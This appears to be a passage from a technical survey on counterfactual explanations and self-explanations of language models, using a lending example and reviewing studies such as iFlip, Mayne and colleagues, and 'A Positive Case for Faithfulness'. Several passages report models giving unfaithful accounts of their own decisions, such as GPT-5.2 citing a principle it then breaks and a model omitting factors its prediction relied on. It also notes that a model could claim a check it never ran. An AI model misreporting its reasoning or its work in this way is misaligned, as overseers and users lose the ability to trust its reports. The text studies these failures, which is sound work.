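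| iFlip with written critique | 99.6%, 0.90 | 90.0%, 0.53 | 56.6%, 0.82 | 68.0%, 0.86 |

iFlip had the highest flip rate in every column. Across all editors and settings, it raised the flip rate by an average of 78.8% relative to the baselines and lowered similarity by 4.95%. The average hides a large cost on news topics, where similarity fell from 0.71 with a single prompt to 0.53. To make a sports story count as business news, the editor may have to write a different story, which says little about the original prediction. The baselines' similarity may also look better than it should. A failed edit that barely touches the text scores close to 1, and the definition of the measure doesn't exclude failures.

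Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the flip rates with the smallest editor, OLMo 2 7B:

| Version | Film reviews | News topics | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt (FIZLE) | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| Loop without feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Loop with randomly chosen words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
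| Loop with important words from SHAP | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| Loop with the model's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Loop with written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

Most of the gain came from checking the edit and trying again. The content of the feedback mattered much less, and randomly chosen words did about as well as important ones. The gain from retrying is unsurprising, since more attempts can only raise the success rate of a loop that stops at its first success.

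The flip rate also fell when the researchers let the editor continue after a success, because some later versions no longer led the model to predict the foil. They conclude that further refinement isn't useful. But the first edit that works is rarely the smallest, and a simpler remedy is to store each version that works, so the explainer can keep looking for a smaller edit and return to the stored one if the search fails.

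In a user study, three people rated edits to ten news articles on a six-point scale. They gave iFlip 5.13 for overall satisfaction, against 2.93 for the single prompt and 2.67 for the prompt with important words. The study is too small to rely on, and the ratings measure plausibility.

iFlip is useful to the lender because it counts an edit to A's letter only if the lender's own model repeatedly approves the edited letter. Someone with query access can run iFlip with written critiques. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that models are often wrong when they propose counterfactuals for their own decisions without this check.

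### Several valid counterfactuals for one refusal

Raising A's income to 30 reverses the refusal, and so does raising the years in the job to 2. Both counterfactuals are true, and which one is closest depends on the distance. The ranges used so far are 100 for income and 10 for years. If the lender used 60, because few of its applicants earn more, and 40, because a career can last that long, the order would reverse:

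| Change to A | Distance with ranges of 100 and 10 | Distance with ranges of 60 and 40 | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 28 to 30 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 1 |
| Years in the job from 1 to 2 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 1 |

Neither set of ranges is wrong, and counting changed entries gives a tie. Whether the lender says A was refused "because of income" therefore depends on a choice of scales that has nothing to do with the model. The lender should preferably report both changes. If it can report only one, it should state the distance it used.

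The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of entries. Three entries can change in 7 combinations, and 20 entries in more than a million. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) notes that the number of counterfactual explanations may grow exponentially with the number of features, but argues that this needn't be a problem because the search can rank them by a measure of relevance to the user. The person who chooses that measure then also determines which explanation ranks first.

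A lender could exploit this. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give an invented example of a woman aged 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the changes that would have got her the loan were:

| Changed version | Entries changed | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
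| Income €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

A lender that promises to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes should report the first, which reveals that the decision depends on gender. A lender that wants to hide this can say, after seeing the candidates, that it uses scaled distance, and report the second. The second is a valid counterfactual, and scaled distance is a standard choice.

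Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect such selection in census records. Their invented provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor would have found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, and the provider's choice was worse than the best available in only 8 of the first 100. The search also involved random choices, which could hide the selection. In 25 of 100 pairs of runs, the search that avoided sensitive entries had fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one. The researchers recommend rules that fix the procedure over attempts to catch cheating afterwards. Under such rules, the lender would publish its distance measure, search program and random settings before explaining any refusal.

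### What a checked flip proves

An explainer who runs the changed application and sees the model approve it knows that the change was enough to get this application approved or, if the model's answers vary between runs, that it reverses the usual answer. This is the strongest claim an outsider can check so directly, because the evidence is the model's own output on the exact input the explanation describes.

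The claim covers only the changed application and doesn't give a rule for others. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines a stricter property, strong validity, under which no input that contains the change may get the original output. "An income of 30" doesn't meet this standard, because the model refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and 2 missed payments. If A gets a raise to 30 but misses another payment before reapplying, the model will refuse again. "An income of 30 and 1 missed payment" does meet the standard, because the model approves everyone with those two values, however long they have been in the job.

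A flip also doesn't show which part of a combined edit mattered. Suppose the search returned an income of 35, 3 years in the job and no missed payments, and the model approved it. The explainer can test each part by keeping some changes and undoing the others:

| Changes kept | Output |
|---|---|
| All three | approved |
| Income and years | approved |
| Income and missed payments | approved |
| Years and missed payments | approved |
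| Income only | approved |
| Years only | approved |
| Missed payments only | refused |

Undoing any one change doesn't reverse the approval. An explainer who stopped after the first four rows might conclude that none of the changes mattered, when in fact the approval depends on having either the income or the years. The explainer has to undo changes cumulatively, leaving each one undone if the model still approves. This takes 10 tests for a text with 10 changed words, while testing every combination would take over 1,000. Each remaining change was needed for approval when it was tested, but a smaller edit may exist.

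MiCE's edit to Linda's letter has this problem. It moved the meeting place, added "on foot", and changed "Our town is small" to "Our house is small". The flip doesn't show whether the last change had any effect. One way to avoid the problem is to change one thing at a time from the start. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) add, remove or replace a single concept in a prompt and record how the model's behaviour changes. They found that adding irrelevant variables to mathematics problems confused GPT-5 but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 models and o4-mini. They use many such edits to write a general summary of a model's behaviour, but an explainer could make the same kind of edit to a single prompt. Single edits miss cases where two changes have an effect only together.

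Applicant D is such a case, and here the search does better than ranking factors one by one. It finds that D would have been approved with an income of 30 and 1 missed payment, and the explainer can tell D this. But the search can't show why both changes were necessary. The lender's rule requires both because it has two separate grounds for refusal. A points-based scoring system, however, could give the same outputs if neither change earned enough points by itself.

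A flip doesn't show that the changed factor was the only reason for the original prediction. Either an income of 30 or a second year in the job would be enough for A's approval.

### Edits that work only on the model

Some changes flip the output for reasons that no applicant would recognise. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, and searching for them is almost the same optimisation problem as searching for a contrastive explanation. HotFlip, a 2018 adversarial method, uses gradients to choose replacement words from the whole vocabulary without considering whether the result makes sense. When McAleese and Keane compared five methods on BERT classifiers, including HotFlip, those that used gradients to choose substitutes flipped the label reliably. However, HotFlip's edits can look unnatural. CLOSS, a later method, uses a language model to limit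 the substitutes to words that are plausible in that position.

An edit can read naturally and still seem an absurd reason for a prediction. In one of MiCE's examples, a film review praised the acting and the characters and ended with a score of 7/10. Changing only the score, to 4/10, made the classifier label the review negative. Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews in which MiCE had changed at most 5% of the text. When the foil was "negative", three of the five items that MiCE removed most disproportionately were the scores 10/10, 8/10 and 7/10. The classifier had learned to rely heavily on the score and may have ignored the rest of the review.

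That counterfactual is faithful, because the prediction depended on the score. It would help a developer who wants to fix the classifier, but not a reader who wants to know what the reviewer disliked. Discarding every odd-looking edit would remove some of the most informative ones. But a strange edit can also flip the output because the input is unlike the model's training data, and it then reveals little about how the model treats normal inputs.

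*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test for the second case. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model classifies correctly, with the same model output along the whole path. Both of A's counterfactuals appear to pass. An income of 30 is one step from the approved applicant with an income of 31, and the model approves everyone in between.

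Suppose that the model also approved incomes between 27.3 and 27.4 because of one odd record in its training data. The closest valid counterfactual for A would then be a pay cut of 600, at a distance of 0.002. But if that record was a mistake, or the model refuses everyone on both sides of this band, no path leads from this counterfactual to a correctly approved applicant.

To estimate how common such pockets are, Laugel and colleagues sampled many points around each input, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class. They grouped the points into chains of close neighbours and checked which chains reached real data. They then ran three search methods on the inputs where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unconnected:

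| Data | Inputs with unconnected counterfactuals nearby | Connected counterfactuals returned by the three methods, on the riskiest inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 41% | 63% to 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | 37% | 67% to 83% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 84% to 100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 93% to 100% |
| Records of reoffending | 81% | 94% to 98% |

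Laugel and colleagues emphasise that the share of connected results fell as low as 63%, but that figure comes from one of the two simplest datasets. On house prices and reoffending, the methods usually returned connected counterfactuals even on the riskiest inputs, so searches often miss the unconnected ones that are common nearby. The risk also depends on the model. Logistic regression has no unconnected regions by design, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, often does.

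For text, the evidence is harder to interpret. El Zini and Awad applied the idea to MiCE and to Polyjuice, which uses a fine-tuned language model to write edits, on 977 restaurant reviews. They measured distance with GPT-2's embeddings. Only about half of the edited reviews were connected at the strictest setting, and more were connected when they relaxed it. They describe this as a connection to the original review, but the definition they borrow requires every text on the path to get the same label, and the original's label differs from the edited review's. They also looked for paths through a limited set of reviews, so a path may seem broken only because the set lacks a review that would fill the gap.

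A lender can run a rough version of the test without the training data. It can create several applications along the straight line between the proposed counterfactual and the nearest approved applicant in its pool, and check that the model approves each one. Passing this check is weaker than being justified, because other paths go untested and the model may have been wrong to approve that applicant. The lender should also check that the changes make sense together. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating a change in income along with a change in career, so that the result describes a realistic situation.

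Several different models can be almost equally accurate on the same task. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) found that counterfactuals chosen to lie near real data remained valid more often when one such model replaced another. But they also proved that these counterfactuals require larger changes under any one fixed model. For example, an income of 30 is the lowest that satisfies the lender's current model. If the lender retrains the model and the threshold moves to 31, an applicant who raised their income to exactly 30 will be refused, while one who copied the real neighbour with 31 will be approved.

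## Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A search can take hundreds of runs of the explained model. If that model is a language model, the explainer can instead ask it which change would have altered its answer. After the lender's model has refused A, the request might be:

> You replied "refuse" to the application above. Change its entries so that you would have replied "approve". Return only the changed application.

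Suppose the model returns an application with an income of 60, 5 years in the job and no missed payments. This is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, which the explainer can check by sending the new application to the model 20 times with the lender's original prompt and settings. The request and the check cost about 60 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. iFlip would send a failed edit back for another attempt, but here the model gets only one.

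### Why the check needs a new conversation

If the explainer runs the check in the same conversation, the model's input still contains its refusal of A, the request for a change and its own proposal. The model has just written an application that it was supposed to approve, so "approve" is the natural next word. The input for a real application with those details would not include that history.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much this matters. They tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model answered a question, then revised the question so that its answer would become a different one that the researchers had chosen. Finally it answered the revised question, once with the earlier conversation in its input and once without. These are some of the validity rates:

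| Task and model | New conversation | Earlier conversation kept |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Mistral 24B | 0% | 86% |
| School mathematics, Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% |
| Income above $50,000, Llama 70B | 67% | 99% |
| Yes-or-no decisions such as loans, Llama 70B | 90% | 77% |
| Film-review sentiment, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 54% |

In one math problem, Ken puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans and then adds enough gummy worms to double the weight. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16. When the researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem in a new conversation, the model answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

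A model that has the earlier conversation in its input can copy the target number without solving the problem, which probably explains the jump to 86%. The low rates in new conversations overstate the problem for a lender, because the model had to hit an exact number, which is harder than flipping a yes-or-no decision, and the prompt allowed it to write only the final answer. But the last two rows of the table show that keeping the conversation can also lower validity, so an explainer can't correct for the conversation's effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

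### Excess distance

A valid counterfactual may still explain very little. The lender's model would approve an applicant with an income of 60, 5 years in the job and no missed payments, but so would almost any lender. A doesn't learn from this example how large a change was necessary.

Excess distance measures how far a valid counterfactual overshoots. With x as the original input, x′ as the model's proposal and x* as the closest input that gets the foil, it is:

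excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

The Gower distance from A to the proposal is (32/100 + 4/10 + 1/5) / 3, or 0.307. The closest approved application, with an income of 30, is 0.007 from A. The excess distance is therefore 0.30, which is 30% of the distance between two applicants at opposite ends of every range.

Computing this requires knowing x*, and nobody can find the closest flip for a long text. For *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues got round this by building three tables that contain every possible input:

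- **Income.** 80 ages and 24 levels of education give 1,920 people. The model predicts whether each earns over $50,000.
- **House prices.** Floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors give 1,600 houses. The model predicts whether each costs over $1.5 million.
- **Heart disease.** Age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol give 1,936 patients. The model predicts whether each has the disease.

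They ran each model on every row and recorded its answers, which gave them its full decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. For any row, x* is the closest row with the opposite answer. Because each answer came from a separate prompt, the same records also serve as the check in a new conversation. The models didn't have to be right about incomes or house prices, since the explanation concerns only their own answers.

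The researchers then asked each model to revise every row so that its answer would change. They used two prompts. One did not mention the size of the change. The other asked for the smallest change that would work, landing "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how to calculate Gower's distance. The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The averages below cover all seven, and the excess distances cover only valid edits:

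| Table | Any change: valid | Any change: excess distance | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, average | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
| Income, o3 | 100% | 0.16 | 49.6% | 0.02 |
| House prices, average | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| House prices, o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40.3% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease, average | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |
| Heart disease, o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 31.8% | 0.02 |

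With the first prompt, the models' edits nearly always flipped their answers but were far larger than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the table (10,000 square feet, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 4 floors) 46% of the time. Like the application with an income of 60, this is a safe guess that o3 could make without knowing where the boundary lies.

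With the second prompt, most edits were too small to flip the answer. The models found the exact smallest change in 14.9% of cases on average, up from 2.9% with the first prompt, and no model exceeded 32% on any table. The excess distances in the last column count only the edits that flipped the answer. A small edit does that mainly when the input was already next to the boundary, so these low distances come mostly from easy cases.

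Most edits fail the check, but those that pass are still useful for explaining a prediction because they are often the smallest change possible. On house prices, o3 found the exact smallest change for 23.9% of rows, which is about six in ten of its edits that passed.

Suppose the lender asks its model for the smallest change that would get A's application approved, and it replies "No missed payments". The model still refuses A after this small edit. The reply "An income of 29" would also have failed, but it would at least have pointed A to the right entry. Validity counts both replies as equal failures. Excess distance ignores both, a limitation that Mayne and colleagues acknowledge.

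### Why the models miss their own boundaries

Some edits might have failed because the model's decision boundary shifts with the wording of the question. An edit could then be right under one wording and wrong under another. To test this, the researchers had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and ran Llama 3.3 70B on all of them at temperature 1. Llama's answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 versions. The test covered only one model and one table. o3 always runs at temperature 1, which makes its single recorded answer per row less reliable. A few of its edits near the boundary may therefore count as failures by chance, but this is unlikely to explain a failure rate of 50% to 68%.

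Another possibility is that the models can't calculate the distance. When given a house and four alternatives and asked which was closest, the three reasoning models chose correctly at least 98% of the time, and the other four 58% to 72%. Arithmetic may therefore hold back the weaker models, but the distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters scored 99.8% on this test, yet only 21% of its smallest-change edits to houses were valid.

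The remaining explanation is that the models can't predict their own answers, or don't try to. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of that model's reasoning texts on house prices and found none that addressed whether the model's own answer would change. The texts were about house prices in general, or about the boundary of some other model that this one couldn't inspect. The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan to propose an edit, predict its own answer, adjust the edit and repeat this for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. In one case, the model cut a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet because this was the smallest change available, and only then reasoned that it "might be enough".

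Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. The task is also hardest near the decision boundary, where the smallest edits that change a model's answer land. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested whether models could predict which requests they would refuse. The models' ability to tell these apart from requests they would answer fell by 40% to 75% near the boundary, partly because their behaviour there varies from run to run.

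Newer models have the same weakness. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested three of them on a word problem in which Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times that, for a total of 623. An edited version added a note that Alex's recorded weight was 497, one pound less than the problem implies. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, but both predicted that the note would make no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted the same and was mostly right, changing its answer in only 3 of 10 runs.

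One study asked 18 models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. Some questions asked a model to write an edit to a prompt that would flip its own answer, and the researchers then reran the model on the edited prompt. Across all nine kinds, the best model scored 0.147 on a scale where 0 means no better than a fixed guess, such as always predicting the most common outcome, and 1 is the maximum. The models' ranking didn't follow their general ability.

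Training can improve these predictions. Zeng and colleagues rewarded three open models for predicting their own behaviour correctly, and all three improved on new datasets. But the models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves, and a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did. *Would this change your answer?* reports a similar result for changed inputs, where a second model trained on the same data predicted as well as the model itself. Both results suggest that the gains come from learning how the model tends to behave, which an outside model can learn too. For a lender, the explained model is therefore a convenient source of proposed counterfactuals, but another trained model may be just as good.

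### Whether larger models do better

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in September 2026. For *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, they tested four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film-review sentiment and on sentence pairs from e-SNLI. Each model classified a text, edited it to get the opposite label with as few changes as possible, and then classified the edited text afresh. These are the flip rates for the Qwen models with the plainest prompt:

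| Parameters | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| 14 billion | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| 32 billion | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| 72 billion | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all models, tasks and prompts, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87. On average, each doubling of size was associated with a 12 percentage point rise in flip rate (95% confidence interval 9 to 15), after adjusting for differences between tasks, model families and prompts. The rise slowed as models got larger. On film reviews, the Qwen models' flip rate rose 48 points between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but only 2 points between 32 and 72 billion.

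Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success at producing counterfactuals. When they asked for the smallest change that would flip a heart disease prediction, Gemma 2 27B gave valid edits 31.6% of the time, almost the same as o3 and well above GPT-4.1's 19.2%. Three differences between the studies explain most of the conflict.

The two studies overlap in model size only among the largest models. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters. In the other study, models with 32 billion or more flipped their answers 82% to 96% of the time, so they had little room to improve. The strong correlation comes largely from very small models that can barely do the task.

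The tasks also differ. In a film review, replacing "dull" with "engaging" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning, so a short edit can land far beyond the decision boundary. Removing 500 square feet from a house changes the evidence only slightly. The wording of the request makes the text task even easier. In the plainest prompt, the review "was classified as" negative, and the model is asked for changes that would make "the classifier" predict positive. The prompt doesn't mention that the model is the classifier. The model can succeed by writing something that any reader would call positive, which requires skill at the task but no knowledge of its own boundary.

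Finally, the two studies define a minimal edit differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived the edit, and they say this doesn't show that the edit was the smallest possible. A model that rewrites 20 words of a 230-word review leaves 91% of it unchanged, although changing one word might have been enough. Excess distance would detect this, but it requires knowing the closest edit that flips the answer, which they couldn't compute for free text. Their results show that larger models are better at writing edits that flip the answer, but not whether they are better at finding the boundary.

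Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results with the plain prompt suggest that larger models produce valid counterfactuals more often, although they write that smaller models tended to do so. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six datasets. The larger model had higher validity in 12 of the 18 comparisons, the smaller in 5, and they tied in one.

### Asking for the reasons first

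A natural way to improve the edit is to have the model list the words that mattered and then change only those. Kalyvas and colleagues compared this with the plain prompt and with a version in which the model wrote its edit in the same conversation as its original answer. In all three, the final check was separate. They also measured how many of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. Averaged over the ten models and both tasks, their results were:

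| Prompt | Flip rate | Share of text unchanged | Edits on words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61.8% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Same conversation as the answer | 65.4% | 0.76 | 43% |
| Important words first | 62.9% | 0.80 | 46% |

Listing the words first produced smaller edits that looked more human, but these flipped the answer less often than edits written in the same conversation. On average they did about as well as the plain prompt, though they did worse on both tasks for the three Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters. The drop was much larger when Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had Llama 70B name its reasons before revising yes-or-no decisions such as loans, with validity falling from 90% to 47%.

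The lender's example suggests one reason. If the model lists "missed payment" as the important entry and can change only that, no edit it makes to A's application will change the prediction. The edit would still look sensible to a loan officer, and this agreement with human reasons would make the false explanation more convincing.

### Starting a search from the model's reply

The reply that overshoots is more useful to the lender than the one that changes too little, because a search can start from an edit that already changes the decision. The explainer can undo the edit's changes one by one, as in the earlier search that began with an income of 40, and can repeatedly halve the remaining gap in income instead of trying every value. This takes eight applications, including the first check, or 160 runs, and costs about $4.50. Searching A's form directly costs less, but for a covering letter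 a valid first edit can save much of the work.

A model can also run such checks itself if its developer lets it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a changed situation. Its remedy is to let the model call a fresh copy of itself through its API and read the answer instead of guessing. The lender should still require a record of those calls, because the model could report a result without having run the check.

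## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

The checks so far test one claim at a time by editing an entry and rerunning the model. Another kind of test measures whether the whole explanation helps a reader predict the model's output on similar inputs, as a faithful explanation should.

The usual test uses a simulator, a person or model that does the predicting, and has five steps:

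1. Record the explained model's output on an input, along with an explanation of that output.
2. Choose a related input and record the model's output on it, but don't show this to the simulator.
3. Give the simulator the original input, the model's output on it and the related input, and ask what the model will answer this time.
4. Ask again, with the explanation added.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and compare the simulator's accuracy with and without explanations.

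Suppose the simulator knows that the model refused applicant A and has to predict the model's decisions on four related applications under the lender's original rule. Without an explanation, it might predict refusal every time. The true explanation is "The model refused A because A earns under 30 and has held the job for under 2 years." The false one is "The model refused A because of the missed payment."

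| Application (income, years, missed payments) | Model's output | Prediction without explanation | With the true explanation | With the false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (27, 1, 1) | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| (28, 1, 0) | refused | refused | refused | approved |
| (33, 1, 1) | approved | refused | approved | refused |
| (28, 5, 1) | approved | refused | approved | refused |
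| Correct | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

### Simulatability gain

The simulatability gain is the difference between the two accuracies:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The true explanation has a gain of 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, and the false one has a gain of 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25.

A simulator that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 0.10, so researchers often divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

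normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a simulator's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so they removed 30% of its errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30. The score becomes unstable when the simulator is already very accurate without explanations. A fall from 0.98 to 0.97 is one extra error per hundred predictions, but its normalised gain is −0.50.

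An explanation can correct some predictions and spoil others, so a gain is also a net figure. Suppose the rise from 0.70 to 0.79 was measured on 100 pairs. If the explanations corrected 12 predictions and spoiled 3, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04 on a two-sided sign test). If they corrected 20 and spoiled 11, the gain is the same but p is 0.15. The explainer should report both counts.

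A low normalised gain doesn't always mean the explanation is bad. *Self-CTRL* trained models either to explain their behaviour better or to behave more consistently with their explanations. The second kind of training raised the accuracy of a simulator that never saw the explanations from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for explanations to improve its predictions.

### Self-explanations of 18 models

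*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* introduced the normalised gain and applied it to 18 models released in 2025, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions that had two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its choices.

The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of inputs from each of seven sources. Five are tables of records of real people, and the sixth is a synthetic table of employees who may be about to quit. For the seventh, a program generated dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. In the six tables, the two inputs in a pair differ in one or two entries. The researchers also tried an earlier method that changes one concept at a time, but it produced impossible combinations, such as a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

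Five models acted as simulators. These are their average accuracies for some of the explained models:

| Explained model | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

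All 18 models had a positive gain, and the table includes the lowest and highest normalised gains. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

Some models answered the same question differently on different runs, so perfect prediction was not possible. A simulator that always knew the model's most common answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall from 100% has other causes.

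Averages also hide large differences between sources. The normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes predictions and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma 3 model made the simulators less accurate. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain was −30.4%.

Part of the gain came from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict that the model would change its answer when it didn't. Without an explanation, they made this error in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the simulator. Explanations cut that to 12% to 20%. The researchers count this as a benefit of explanations, but simply telling the simulators that the model rarely changes its answer would also reduce the error, and the study didn't include that comparison.

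The gain also depends on the simulator's ability. Explanations raised the accuracy of the three weakest simulators by 11 to 12 percentage points, but raised that of the two strongest, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, by only about 5. Normalising the gain narrows this difference but does not remove it. The average normalised gain was about 34% with Qwen 3 32B as the simulator and 23% with Gemini 3 Flash.

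### Explanations that mislead every simulator

After reading the explanation, all five simulators made the wrong prediction for 5.8% to 15.1% of pairs, depending on the explained model. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was highest for the smallest models and ranged from 5.8% to 8.8% for the commercial ones. The definition doesn't require any simulator to have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may be hard to predict rather than misleading.

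One explanation was clearly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the four women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma.

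The researchers looked for the features that make explanations misleading. In the breast cancer records, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead every simulator when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. In the income records, a difference in race, sex or age barely changed the rate. They conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use task-related facts and are not systematically hiding social bias. This conclusion concerns averages, and in one income case Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out race and marital status, although its prediction changed when these entries did.

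### A model's own explanation against an outsider's

A reader might predict better after reading any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. These are the normalised gains for the top three models in each family:

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
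|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation helped significantly more than the substitute in every family, but the substitute still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the simulators learned was not specific to the model being explained. For example, if several models predict higher earnings for people with more education, an explanation from any of them helps to predict the others.

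One example illustrates the remainder. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a related employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five simulators predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

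The experiment doesn't establish that models have knowledge of themselves that no one could get from their inputs and outputs, although the researchers interpret the advantage as evidence of this. The outside models had explained their own answers and had never studied the model they stood in for. An outsider who had seen 40 of that model's decisions might have closed the gap of 2 to 4 points. In the training studies described earlier, outside models that learned from the same data predicted a model's behaviour about as well as the model itself did.

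### Chain of thought and quoted passages

Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation on reading questions. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passage can't answer. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, then had to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. There were 1,204 pairs, and a prediction counted only if it matched the model's answer exactly. The gains in percentage points were:

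| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Template quoting the most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template naming the most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

For Llama, the chain of thought corrected 332 predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the gains for Llama were 17.9 points from chain of thought and 1.6 points from reasons written after the answer.

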